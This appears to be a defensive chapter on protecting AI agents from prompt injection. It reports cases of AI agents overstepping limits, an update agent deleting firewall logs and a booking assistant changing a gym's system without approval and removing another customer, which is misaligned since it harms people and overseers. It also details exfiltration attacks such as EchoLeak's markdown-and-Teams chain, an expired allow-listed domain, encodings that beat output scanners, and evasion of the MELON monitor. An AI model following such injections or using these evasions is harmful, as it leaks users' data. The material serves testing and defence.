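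Cline has since stopped using the cache in jobs that hold publishing credentials, and it no longer keeps permanent npm tokens. Each release now carries a signed record of the code and the job that produced it. When Cline replaces a credential, it checks that the old one no longer works. Any future agent that handles issues will have read-only access and no shell.

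## Stopping data from leaving

An attacker who has fooled the model and got past the filters still has to get the data out. Ordinary code can often check this step even when it can't detect the injection, because it only has to compare a web address or recipient with a rule. Microsoft (2025) assumes that some injections will get through to its products, so it also tries to block the routes by which data could leave. Blocking these routes doesn't prevent private data from reaching the wrong person without an attacker, which can happen when a search doesn't check what the user is allowed to see.

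### The routes out

| Route | How data gets out | Fix that suits it |
|---|---|---|
| Images and link previews | An app requests an address containing the data as soon as it displays a message | Don't load outside images, and switch off previews |
| Links in answers | The user clicks a link whose address contains the data | Remove outside links, or show the full address first |
| Web pages and searches | The agent puts the data in an address or a search query | Restrict which addresses and queries the agent can send |
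| Outgoing messages | The agent puts the data in the text or an attachment | Restrict recipients, or have the user approve each message |
| Shared documents | The agent writes the data where outsiders can read it, such as a public code repository | Restrict where the agent can write |
| Logs | Staff or suppliers read stored copies of prompts and tool results | Restrict access to the logs and remove secrets from them |
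| Memory | The agent saves private facts in one session, and an attacker extracts them in another | Keep saved memories out of sessions that read untrusted text |
| Retrieval | A search returns files that the user may not open | Apply the user's access rights before the model reads the results |

Attackers use images because the victim doesn't have to click anything. The model writes an answer containing an image whose address ends with the stolen text, and the user's browser sends that address to the attacker's server to display the image. Messaging apps can also leak data this way when they fetch a linked page to show a preview. The security company PromptArmor found that the agent OpenClaw is exposed to this by default when people use it through Telegram. On Slack, a program can switch off previews for the messages it posts, a remedy Willison (2024) credits to Johann Rehberger.

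A link sends data only if the user clicks it, but the user may not be able to see what data it contains. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's mail and files. A phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and add what it found to a link in invisible characters. Researchers discovered the flaw in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July. Amazon dealt with a similar problem in its Q assistant by no longer displaying links.

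Even a message to the user can leak data. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send mail to the user's own inbox without approval. Willison (2026) reports that these messages could load outside images, so data left when the user opened a message. The data could include OneDrive download links that work without a login, which would let the attacker fetch whole files.

### Leaks without an attacker

When the finance manager's question about a budget brings back colleagues' salaries, the cause is usually an index built with an account that can read everything. The software should first establish who is asking, remove the files she may not open, and only then pass search results to the model. Alpay and Alpay represent this as a projection, a matrix that keeps permitted items and removes the rest. Suppose a search matches a budget, a contract and a salary file, written as $\phi = (1, 1, 1)$, and the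 manager may open only the first two. Then

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G\phi = (1, 1, 0), \qquad (I - G)\phi = (0, 0, 1).$$

The last vector is the unauthorised part, here the salary file. If the system prompt merely tells the model not to reveal salaries, the file is still in the model's context, and a reworded question might extract it. If the software applies $G$ before passing anything to the model, the model can reveal the salaries only by guessing them or finding them elsewhere. The index also has to be updated when access changes, or an employee who moves to another department will keep receiving the old department's files.

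This fix does little against an attacker who targets the manager, because she is entitled to read the contracts the attacker wants. A list of permitted web addresses would not stop the salary leak, because the data stays inside the company. A company therefore needs both. Microsoft also lets customers label sensitive files and stop Copilot from summarising them, even for employees who are allowed to open them. This helps in both cases, but employees lose Copilot's help with those files.

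Leaked system prompts get more attention than they deserve. An outsider gains little from a prompt that only describes the assistant's job. A leak does harm when the prompt contains a password or another customer's data, or when the company relies on the prompt's rules staying secret. Companies can prevent this harm by keeping secrets out of the prompt and enforcing important rules in code.

Memorised training data matters mainly when it includes private records. Access rights on the file search can't stop the model from leaking these records, because it may reproduce one without searching for it. The company should remove private records before training, or offer the model only to people who are allowed to see all of them.

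### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found a way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an employee one email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains how the attack passed each of Copilot's protections:

1. Microsoft ran a classifier to catch injected instructions. The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI or Copilot, so the classifier let it through.
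2. Copilot retrieves only material related to the user's question. The attackers wrote a long email with headings such as employee onboarding, HR questions and leave of absence, and repeated the instructions under each. Copilot then retrieved part of it for questions on many topics.
3. The instructions told the model to take the most sensitive information in its context and add it to a web address. Nothing stopped text from an outsider's email from directing how the model used internal files.
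4. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but only in the common form `[text](address)`. Markdown, the formatting language Copilot uses, also lets a writer put the address on a separate line and refer to it by a label. Copilot didn't recognise that form.
5. An exclamation mark in front of the link turned it into an image, so the browser would request the address without a click.
6. The browser still refused to load images from unknown domains, because Copilot's page came with a content security policy, a list of the domains from which it may load images. The list included Microsoft Teams, which had a preview service that would fetch any address given to it. The browser asked Teams for the image, and Teams requested the attacker's address with the stolen data in it.

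The email also told its recipient never to refer to it, for "compliance" reasons, so Copilot didn't cite it as a source. The user still had to ask Copilot something, but didn't have to open the email or click on anything. The researchers first used SharePoint for the last step, but that required the user to accept an invitation to the attacker's site, so they looked further and found a way to use Teams.

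Microsoft gave the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, a severity of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, and the details became public on 11 June. Microsoft reported no attacks on customers.

Ravia doesn't say which step of the attack Microsoft blocked. Reddy and Gujral (2025) write in *EchoLeak* that Microsoft now strips reference-style links and embedded images from outside content, and has reportedly added options that stop Copilot from drawing on outside communications, such as strangers' emails, in certain contexts. They worked from public reports and didn't reproduce the attack. Microsoft's own account of its defences doesn't mention EchoLeak, but it describes a similar response to an earlier image leak that Rehberger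 had reported. Microsoft used ordinary code to block that route, and later related ones such as certain untrusted links. The evidence therefore suggests that Microsoft blocked the formatting that carried the data out, though none of these accounts confirms it. Cleaning only the incoming email would probably be a weak fix, since an attacker could describe the link in words and have the model write it.

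Reddy and Gujral expect that a strict list of allowed image sources would have stopped the automatic leak, as would a proxy that fetches only images the company has signed. Copilot already had a list of allowed sources, but one of them would forward requests anywhere. They expect that tagging outside text or scanning answers for personal data would not have been enough alone.

### ForcedLeak and the ageing of an allow-list

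An allow-list, which is a list of permitted destinations, can also become unsafe without anyone changing it. Salesforce's Agentforce lets sales staff ask an agent about their customer records. Some of those records come from Web-to-Lead, a form on a company's website that any visitor can fill in.

Researchers at Noma Security, including Sasi Levi, submitted a sales lead through a form and included a list of instructions in it. When an employee later asked Agentforce about the lead, the agent followed the instructions. According to Willison, the first two were harmless questions about how many leads there were and what colour red and yellow make. The third asked for the leads' email addresses, and the fourth asked for an image whose URL contained those addresses.

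Salesforce's content security policy should have stopped the image from loading, but it still allowed images from my-salesforce-cms.com, a domain whose registration had expired. Anyone could buy the domain for $5, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. The researchers registered it, and the leads' data appeared in their server's logs.

Noma reported the flaw to Salesforce on 28 July 2025. Salesforce began enforcing a new protection on 8 September, and the flaw became public on 25 September (ThaiCERT, *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*). Salesforce re-secured the expired domain and corrected its browser policy. The Hacker News (2025) reports that it also stopped its agents from sending output to addresses that are not on a trusted list. This restriction takes effect before the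 browser policy does, so a single bad entry in that policy is no longer enough to expose the data.

The domain could become dangerous without any change to Salesforce's code, and a test that the browser loaded images only from listed domains would still have passed. Someone has to check regularly that each listed domain still belongs to the expected owner and remove the ones nobody uses.

Other lists allowed domains that attackers didn't own but could still use to collect data. Superhuman, an email application with an AI assistant, allowed images from docs.google.com. Google Forms runs on that domain and saves data sent to it in a web address, so an email with injected instructions could make the assistant submit the contents of dozens of other emails to an attacker's form. Claude Cowork could reach Anthropic's API, so an attacker could have the agent upload the user's files to the attacker's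 Anthropic account. Google's programming tool Antigravity allowed webhook.site, a service for recording incoming requests.

In each case, knowing that a domain's owner was trustworthy wasn't enough to tell whether an outsider could receive data through it. Willison thinks the ability to send data out is generally the easiest part of the lethal trifecta to remove, but he also says that finding domains that can't leak data is tricky. Google avoids this problem for images by not displaying any from external addresses in Gemini, according to a statement quoted by Checkmarx.

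### Safe Url

An agent that researches the open web can't work if it's restricted to a short list of domains. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two further objections to such lists. Many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a request can start at a trusted domain and end at an attacker's. A strict list also produces frequent warnings, so people learn to click through them.

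OpenAI's alternative, Safe Url, checks the exact address instead of the domain. OpenAI runs a crawler that records public web addresses and has no access to users' conversations or accounts. Before an agent loads an address, Safe Url looks for it in the crawler's index. If the address is there, somebody published it independently of this conversation, so it is unlikely to contain the user's secrets, and the agent loads it. An attacker's page might be in the index, but the same address with the manager's password-reset link added to the end would not be.

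If the address isn't in the index, the software either blocks the request and prompts the agent to try another way, or shows the user the address and lets them decide whether to open it. OpenAI doesn't explain in its posts what determines which of these happens. The same protection covers navigation and bookmarks in the Atlas browser, and searches in Deep Research, ChatGPT's tool for long research tasks.

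The ShadowLeak attack on Deep Research shows why the check has to run on OpenAI's side. A crafted email made the agent search a connected Gmail account and open an attacker's web address with the findings attached. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's company might have found no trace of it in its own browser or device records. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. There was no evidence of victims.

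Safe Url makes no promise about whether a page is truthful or contains an injection. It can also leak in small pieces. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* describes a method that Rehberger first published in 2023 and that OpenAI's technical paper also acknowledges. The attacker needs 36 pages that are already in the index, one for each letter and digit, and has the agent visit them in the order that spells out the secret. If the attacker has $N$ indexed pages, $k$ visits can carry up to

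$$k \log_2 N \text{ bits.}$$

An eight-character password of lower-case letters and digits contains about 41 bits, so leaking it takes eight visits with 36 pages to choose from, or four with 4,096. Rehberger suggests storing pages for a few minutes or refusing to visit the same address twice in a session, which would make the method harder but not stop it. He also warns that a developer at OpenAI might build a new feature without the check, as happened when the macOS and iOS apps lacked an earlier version of it.

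A letter-by-letter attack has already worked on another product, Claude. Its page-reading tool could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared in a page it had already read. Ayush Paul built a site that posed as a security check and told Claude to prove who its user was by following links one letter at a time. Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer, which came from its memories of earlier conversations. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and has since stopped the tool from following links in the pages it reads.

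### A closed list and a confidentiality instruction

A company can also tell the model to keep a secret. In August 2026, Rahman and Kim tested this on GPT-4o, using the secret token and disguised web pages from their test of the planner and reader split. They varied the wording of the instruction and compared the instruction with a closed list containing only the trusted host.

| Protection | Attempts that leaked the token |
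|---|---|
| No confidentiality instruction | 38.1% |
| Ordinary instruction not to disclose the token | 31.9% |
| Instruction naming forbidden acts, such as signing, encoding and logging | 48.8% |
| The same instruction with the words "in any form" | 0% |
| Closed list of destinations | 0%, by construction |

The ordinary instruction made little difference. Two runs of the same set-up produced 51 and 64 leaks in 160 attempts, so the gap between the first two rows could be chance. Adding "in any form" to the list of forbidden acts stopped all 120 attempts, but without that phrase the token leaked in 39 of 80. A defence that depends so heavily on one phrase might fail against an untested page. Attackers can also experiment with their own wording. For one kind of disguise, Rahman and Kim calculated that trying three versions gave about a 96% chance that at least one would work.

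The closed list doesn't depend on anyone's wording, because ordinary code compares the destination host with the trusted one before each request and blocks everything else. One page used a host whose name began like the trusted host's, and GPT-4o sent the token there in 70% of attempts. Code that compares the full names would block those requests. The zero follows from the rule, so it doesn't measure how well the list would work in a real product. Rahman and Kim also didn't measure how many legitimate requests a closed list would block.

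Another of their defences checked what the agent sent instead of where it sent it. The first version searched outgoing text for the token, so the attackers wrote pages that asked for it in a disguised form, such as reversed or in hexadecimal. The leak rate fell only from 56.7% to 50.0%. A second version decoded those disguises before searching and caught them all, but it missed every attempt that used ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4o could correctly produce five of the six encodings tested, which gives an attacker several to choose from.

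### When destinations have to stay open

The mail assistant can't be limited to a closed list of recipients if its job is to answer new suppliers. A hijacked assistant could encode part of a secret in a polite reply to a supplier through its choice of greeting, the order of its sentences or an invented reference number. The recipient is allowed, and the text contains nothing a scanner would recognise. If each reply has 16 equally natural versions, it carries four bits, so four replies are enough to leak a four-digit PIN. Limiting the number of messages slows the leak but does little to protect a secret as short as a PIN. Microsoft notes that an agent can leak a single bit by calling or not calling a tool, if the attacker can observe the effect.

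For open destinations, Rahman and Kim propose marking the secret where it enters the system and refusing any output derived from it, however the model has encoded it. FIDES does this with its confidentiality labels. But a useful reply to a supplier often derives from a private contract, so the company would have to decide which suppliers may receive text based on which files, or have the manager check those replies herself. She could check the facts in a reply, but she would have no reason to suspect that its greeting encoded a secret.

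The surest way to protect a secret is to keep it out of any session that writes to outsiders. The planner and reader split keeps secrets from the model that reads outside text, and the company can apply the same separation to whole tasks. For example, an assistant that answers routine mail can't encode a salary in its replies if it has no access to the salary files.

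## Testing whether a fix holds

Suppose testers find that an email with a fake invoice query makes the mail assistant forward a contract, and the company adds a filter. An engineer reruns the stored email, and the assistant no longer forwards anything. This shows only that the original email no longer works, and an attacker might still succeed with a differently worded one.

A static test runs a fixed set of attacks against a defence. An adaptive test lets an attacker try the defended system repeatedly and change the attack after each failure. The same fix can pass one test and fail the other.

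### Why replaying old attacks misleads

An attack developed by trial and error fits the system it was tried on, so many kinds of change to that system can stop the attack from working. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) replayed 62 successful series of attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacks worked in 67% of trials on the model they had first broken and in 12% of trials on the other two. If a company changed its model and installed a filter in the same week, its stored attacks could fail because of the new model, and the company could wrongly credit the filter.

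Public attack collections are also a weak test because designers often build their defences with the same examples. A defence can block the whole collection and still miss a new attack. Google found a similar gap. Attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0 mostly failed on Gemini 2.5, but new attacks generated with the same methods often worked.

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences for agents with adaptive attacks. The attacks got past all eight, with success rates above 50%.

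### Four ways to attack a defence

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations published a larger test. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 defences, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero. All their attacks follow the same loop:

1. Propose: write one or more candidate attacks.
2. Score: run them against the defended system and measure how close each came to working.
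3. Select: keep the most promising ones.
4. Update: use what the scores revealed to change how the next candidates are written.

Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways. They consider gradient attacks such as GCG unreliable for language models and used them against only one defence.

In the reinforcement learning attacks, a language model with no safety training received the methods section of the paper describing the defence. It had five tries per session, saw the target's response and a score after each try, and learned from 32 sessions per target.

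The search attacks used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite earlier attempts. A second model graded each result from 1 to 10, and a program kept a varied pool of the best attempts. The grades showed which failed attempts had come close. Each search could query the target up to 800 times.

The fourth method was a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it processed their text. Shorter attacks earned more points, which encouraged contestants to keep improving attacks that already worked.

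### What happened to the 12 defences

Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the defences on scenarios from AgentDojo. The table gives results for seven on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attack success is the share of scenarios in which the attack worked, and the search counts as successful in a scenario if any of its attempts worked.

| Defence | Fixed attack | Search attack | Normal tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
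| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |

Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, both rely on wording in the prompt. Nasr and colleagues report that fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, while search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Replacing fixed attacks with search raised the success rate against spotlighting from 1% to 99% on Meta-SecAlign, but only from 0% to 47% on GPT-5 Mini. Search broke 75% of scenarios on GPT-5 Mini without any defence, so spotlighting may have helped there, although results vary a lot between runs. A third prompting defence, RPO, uses an optimised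 prompt to prevent jailbreaks. Reinforcement learning broke it in 98% of cases and gradient attacks in 96%.

Three defences rely on training. The attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign rose from 2% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks to 96% when attackers searched for new ones. StruQ failed in every case tested, for example when the injected text posed as a system message requiring a "validation token" at the start of the answer. Circuit Breakers, which trains models to resist jailbreaks, also failed every time. In earlier research on image classifiers, training made models meaningfully more robust only when researchers generated new attacks during training, and only against similar attacks. GPT-Red and IH-Challenge do generate attacks during training, so these three failures don't show how well OpenAI's approach works.

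With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search got past PIGuard in 71% of scenarios and past each of the other three filters in at least 90%. But the agent completed only 39% of normal tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without a filter. The search also had access to each filter's confidence score, which outsiders seldom see. One attack that got past the Protect AI filter looked like ordinary office mail and claimed that company policy required anyone who rescheduled a meeting to delete a certain tracking file.

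The last two defences depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel instructs a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and flags the text as suspicious if the model doesn't repeat the key. The reinforcement learning attack passed this check by gradually changing the model's task from a question about a text's sentiment to one about spam. The model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy.

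MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless request to summarise the tool results. If both runs make the same tool call, MELON treats the call as coming from injected text. On Llama-3.3-70B, the search broke 76% of scenarios when the attacker didn't know about the second run. When the attacker knew the design, the attack included an instruction to behave innocently if the task was a summary, and the success rate rose to 95%.

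### People against automated search

People collectively broke all 29 scenarios that both they and the search attempted, while the search broke 69%. This compares hundreds of people with a single run of the search per scenario, and several independent runs might have narrowed the gap. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best broke 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

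The contest also showed that a defence can make attacks harder without stopping them. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. On GPT-5 at low reasoning effort, the rate rose from 1.9% to 2.4%. These rates are rough because contestants chose where to focus their effort, but a roughly 28-fold reduction could matter to a company that blocks a sender after a few suspicious messages. Nasr and colleagues didn't set out to measure how much harder a defence makes an attack. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and tested whether each defence could be broken.

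They state other limits too. They tested the defences on different benchmarks, so the scores can't be used to rank them. Automated attackers are still unreliable, and a failed automated attack doesn't prove that a defence works. They also left out designs such as CaMeL, in which the planner never reads the attacker's text, because the attack would fail in most of the chosen scenarios. A fair test of those designs needs tasks in which the next step depends on outside text.

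### What changes over 15 rounds

Newer models can seem almost invulnerable when an attacker gets only one try. Jain and colleagues tested three models in 21 scenarios, with each model attacking itself and the other two. In one scenario, an author's reply to reviewers contained forged scores meant to get a paper accepted. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see its earlier attempts and the target's answers, while the target started each round with no memory of the previous ones.

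| Target | Series broken in round 1 | Series broken by round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The success rate was still rising when the attacks stopped, so a longer test would probably have found more failures. Part of the rise came from having more tries, and part came from attackers learning from failed attempts. In a separate test on three scenarios, attackers had 15 attempts in each series. Those who could see their earlier attempts succeeded in 13 of 36 series, while those without that history succeeded in none.

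When the target could remember earlier rounds, attack success fell from 57% to 31% across three scenarios. The mail assistant usually starts a new session for each request, so a test that keeps one conversation open could make the assistant look safer than it is.

The benchmark also shows that a fix can work on one failure and not another. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph that addressed false claims of authority by telling the target to distrust later additions that contradict the original material. Across six scenarios, successful attacks fell from 110 to 70 out of 270. They fell from 13 to 0 out of 45 in the scenario with forged review scores, but stayed at 18 out of 45 in one where a coding assistant held another user's password, which the paragraph did not protect.

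These tests used no real tools, and most combinations of attacker, target and scenario had only five series. The results also depended heavily on the scoring rule. A broader check for forbidden text raised the count from 108 to 152 successes out of 945, partly because it included cases where the model repeated text the attacker had supplied.

### Three success rates, worked through

**Claude Opus 4.5.** Gray Swan attacked Opus 4.5 with injections that had already worked on several models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for a single attempt, 33.6% for ten attempts and 63% for a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the longer series would succeed at these rates:

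$$1 - 0.953^{10} \approx 38\%, \qquad 1 - 0.953^{100} \approx 99\%.$$

The measured rate after a hundred attempts is far lower, which suggests that some scenarios are much harder to break than others. If scenario $i$ has its own success rate $p_i$, the share of $m$ scenarios broken within $k$ attempts is

$$S(k) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[1 - (1 - p_i)^k\right].$$

Suppose each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of the scenarios and no chance in the rest. The formula then gives 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly the published figures. Other mixtures would fit too, and some of the scenarios given no chance here might fail after a thousand attempts. But an average of 4.7% can include a group of scenarios that an attacker will nearly always break with enough attempts, and the team should find out which ones they are.

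These attacks came from a fixed collection, so the figures don't measure how well an attacker could do by studying Opus 4.5 and adapting. In its system card, Anthropic expects determined attackers with enough time to do better.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attack attempts in each. With extended thinking and no added safeguards, 0.56% of the 8,000 attempts succeeded, or about 45. An attacker who could keep trying succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios (32.5%).

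Both numbers are correct, but they apply to different kinds of attack. The rate per attempt is more relevant if an attacker sends one email to each of many users. If those users' situations resembled the test, 10,000 emails would produce about 56 successes. The rate per scenario matters when an attacker can keep trying against one target.

Forty scenarios is also a small sample. If they were drawn at random from a larger set of similar scenarios, this attacker could plausibly break between about 20% and 48% of that set. The attacker had practised on the same scenarios with earlier models, an advantage outsiders usually lack, but it had not trained against Opus 5.

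**Claude Opus 5 in a browser.** With auto mode on, no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios, each with ten attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reflects how such a zero can be read. To find the largest failure rate that still fits the result, suppose a share $p$ of all similar scenarios would fail. The chance of seeing no failures in 129 is $(1-p)^{129}$, and setting this to 5% gives

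$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/129} \approx 2.3\%.$$

The result is therefore consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% of scenarios, at 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of scenarios gives approximately this upper limit.

Dividing by all 1,290 attempts would understate the limit, at 0.23% of scenarios, because the ten attempts in each scenario share the same task and setting and so provide little evidence about other scenarios. Even the 2.3% limit assumes that the scenarios resemble real use and that real attackers are no better than the testers. Without auto mode, attackers succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios, so much of the protection depends on auto mode, which a future attack might get past.

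### A test plan for the mail assistant

The company can plan a proper test of its new filter by first deciding what the attacker knows. Testers should have the system prompt, a description of the filter and, if possible, its scores. MELON's result shows how much a test can miss if the attacker doesn't know how the defense works. Testers should also see the assistant's tool calls, to tell which part of an attack failed.

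The team should fix the attacker's budget in advance and report it with the result. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so 200 attempts per scenario is a reasonable start. The team should plot successes against attempts and continue if the curve is still rising. It should also use several attacker models. Jain and colleagues found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks with three attackers as with the best one alone, though the three together ran three times as many series. The engineers who built the filter should also spend a few days attacking it, because they know where it is weakest.

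The test scenarios should cover every path on the company's map from outside text to a harmful action. Some should come from people who didn't work on the fix, and the developers shouldn't see those until the test. The number needed depends on what the company wants to claim. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, the company needs 299 scenarios without a failure, since $0.99^{299} \approx 5\%$.

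At 200 attempts each, 299 scenarios require almost 60,000 runs. The team can save money by running the stored attacks first, then 20 adaptive scenarios. If the filter fails on these, the team can postpone the full test. If the fix is ordinary code, such as removing the send function, engineers can check directly that no call to that function gets through, and then let attackers look for other ways to send the data.

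Ordinary code should check whether an attack succeeded, for instance by testing whether a contract reached an outside address. Someone should also read a sample of successes and failures, because an automated attacker can raise its score in ways that reveal nothing useful about the defence. In one of Nasr and colleagues' tests, the attacker did this by repeating a phrase many times.

The team then runs the assistant on the same normal tasks with and without the filter. These should include legitimate invoice queries and requests to send a contract, since the filter is most likely to obstruct those. To measure false alarms, the team also runs the filter on several thousand harmless emails from the company's archive. Both measurements are necessary because the assistant can complete its test tasks even when the filter holds back a real supplier's email.

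Before seeing any results, the team writes down its rule for release. The thresholds below are examples, and a company would set its own according to how much damage a failure would do.

| What the team measures | Test | Release only if |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts or payments sent to an attacker | 299 new scenarios, 200 attempts each | No scenario fails |
| Misleading summaries | 100 scenarios, before and after | The reduction is larger than chance would explain |
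| Normal work | 500 tasks, before and after | At most 10 fewer tasks completed |
| False alarms | 3,000 harmless emails | At most 3 blocked |

If attackers break 30 of 100 scenarios before the fix and 20 of 100 afterwards, the fix appears to have cut failures by a third. But if the team treats the two tests as separate samples, the true change could plausibly be anything from a 22-point reduction to a two-point increase. Using the same scenarios both times usually gives a clearer answer, because the team can count how many changed from broken to safe and how many changed from safe to broken.

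If the filter fails, the team can improve it and test again, but the new test needs new scenarios because the old ones have influenced the fix. Repeated testing also gives a bad fix more chances to pass by luck. If an inadequate filter has a 5% chance of passing each test, it has a $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$ chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests. After two or three failures, the company would do better to remove the assistant's ability to send contracts than to keep adjusting the filter until it passes.

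## Handling failures after release

A mail assistant that passes every release test can still forward a contract to a stranger a week later. The company then has to notice the failure, halt the assistant, limit the damage and repair the cause. How well it can do this depends largely on what its software recorded before the failure.

### What to log, and what should raise an alert

An agent's log has to show what the model read before each action, since the cause may be one sentence in an email. David C suggests recording the model's full input and output if necessary, along with its tool calls. For the finance manager's assistant, the record of one request could include:

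- her request, and the versions of the model, system prompt and filter rules;
- every email, file and web page the assistant read, with its sender or address;
- each tool call, with its arguments, the credential it used and its result, including failures;
- each approval, with what the screen showed her;
- everything the assistant sent out, and where it went;
- every change to the assistant's saved memories, with the text that prompted it.

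The agent shouldn't be able to change this record. In a scenario from a guide by ASD's ACSC, someone asks an update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. The guide says operators should deny agents write access to logs and hold any deletion request until a person has reviewed it. It also acknowledges that agents' logs are often so long and repetitive that people struggle to find anything in them.

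Software therefore has to pick out the records worth reading. For the mail assistant, it could raise an alert when the assistant:

- reads a stranger's email and then contacts an address the manager has never used;
- opens files that have nothing to do with her request;
- makes several tool calls in a row that fail;
- does something other than what it told her it would do;
- tries to change its own permissions.

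Failed calls deserve attention because, as David C points out, an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and each failed attempt raises an alert with probability $a$. If the attempts are independent, the chance that an alert comes before the first success is

$$\frac{(1-p)\,a}{1-(1-p)(1-a)}.$$

If each attempt at an attack has a 5% chance of succeeding, and each failed attempt has a 10% chance of alerting the company, the company gets a warning before the first success about 66% of the time. If attempts succeed half the time, that falls to 9%. An attacker who can practise on their own copy of the product leaves no failed calls in the company's log.

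### Stopping the agent and cleaning up

Suppose an alert shows that the assistant read a fake invoice query and sent a contract to an unknown address. The company could respond in this order:

1. Pause the assistant for all users, including any scheduled tasks, with a switch that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation.
2. Revoke its credentials and check that the old ones no longer work, a step that Cline missed.
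3. Copy the logs, the saved memories and the malicious email before changing anything.
4. Search the logs for other sessions that read the same email or contacted the same address.
5. Remove the email from mailboxes and the search index, and clean the assistant's memory.
6. Reverse whatever actions can be reversed, and tell the people affected.

Cleaning the assistant's memory matters because an injection can copy itself into saved notes and take effect again later, as Greshake and colleagues showed. Deleting the suspicious note may not be enough, because the assistant could have written others based on it. If each memory has a record of its origin, the company can delete everything that came from the email that carried the injection. Otherwise it has to restore a copy from before the attack and lose the legitimate memories saved since.

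The people affected include the manager and the supplier named in the contract. They need to know what data left, when, and where it went. If the log shows that the assistant opened a file but not what it sent, the company can only tell them that their data may have leaked.

The same procedure applies when there is no attacker. In a notice of 11 August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes an AI assistant that changed a gym's booking system without approval so that it could reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. That customer had never used the assistant, so only the gym could have told them what had happened.

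### What governments asked of operators in 2026

CISA (2026), the US government's cyber security agency, announced the joint guide from ASD's ACSC and its partners on 1 May. The guide addresses developers, vendors and operators separately, though much of its advice on running agents applies to both vendors and operators. It asks them to:

- start with little access and autonomy, and expand or withdraw them according to results;
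- write and test procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from a compromised agent;
- issue credentials for high-impact actions only at the moment of use;
- rank actions by likely impact and by how easily someone can reverse them;
- state in policy who is legally accountable for what the agent does.

Developers should build in a way to return an agent to an earlier version that worked. In its 24 July guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also recommends live monitoring and a way to interrupt an agent during a task.

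The guide's strictest recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data. This would exclude a finance manager's inbox, which contains contracts and password-reset links. If a company gives her a mail assistant anyway, the guide has no tougher standard for that case. It also sets no deadline for stopping an agent and no minimum period for keeping logs, so two companies could both claim to follow it while responding at very different speeds.

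### Why repair differs from patching

Programmers can usually fix ordinary software by finding the faulty code, changing it and showing that the same input no longer causes the failure. An injection often can't be fixed this way because no line of code is at fault. A model that followed one piece of injected text might follow another, so the company has to choose between repairs that differ in speed and coverage. The times below are rough.

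| Repair | Who can make it | Time | What it stops | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a filter rule | Application builder, or the model developer for filters in its own service | Hours | The known attack and close variants | More false alarms |
| Retrain the model | Model developer | Weeks or months | Part of a wide range of attacks | Other behaviour may change |
| Block a route out | Application builder | Days or weeks | Leaks by that route | Some links, images or destinations stop working |
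| Remove a permission or require approval | Application builder or customer | Minutes or hours | Any attack that needs the permission, or gives it to the approver to catch | A feature, or users' time |

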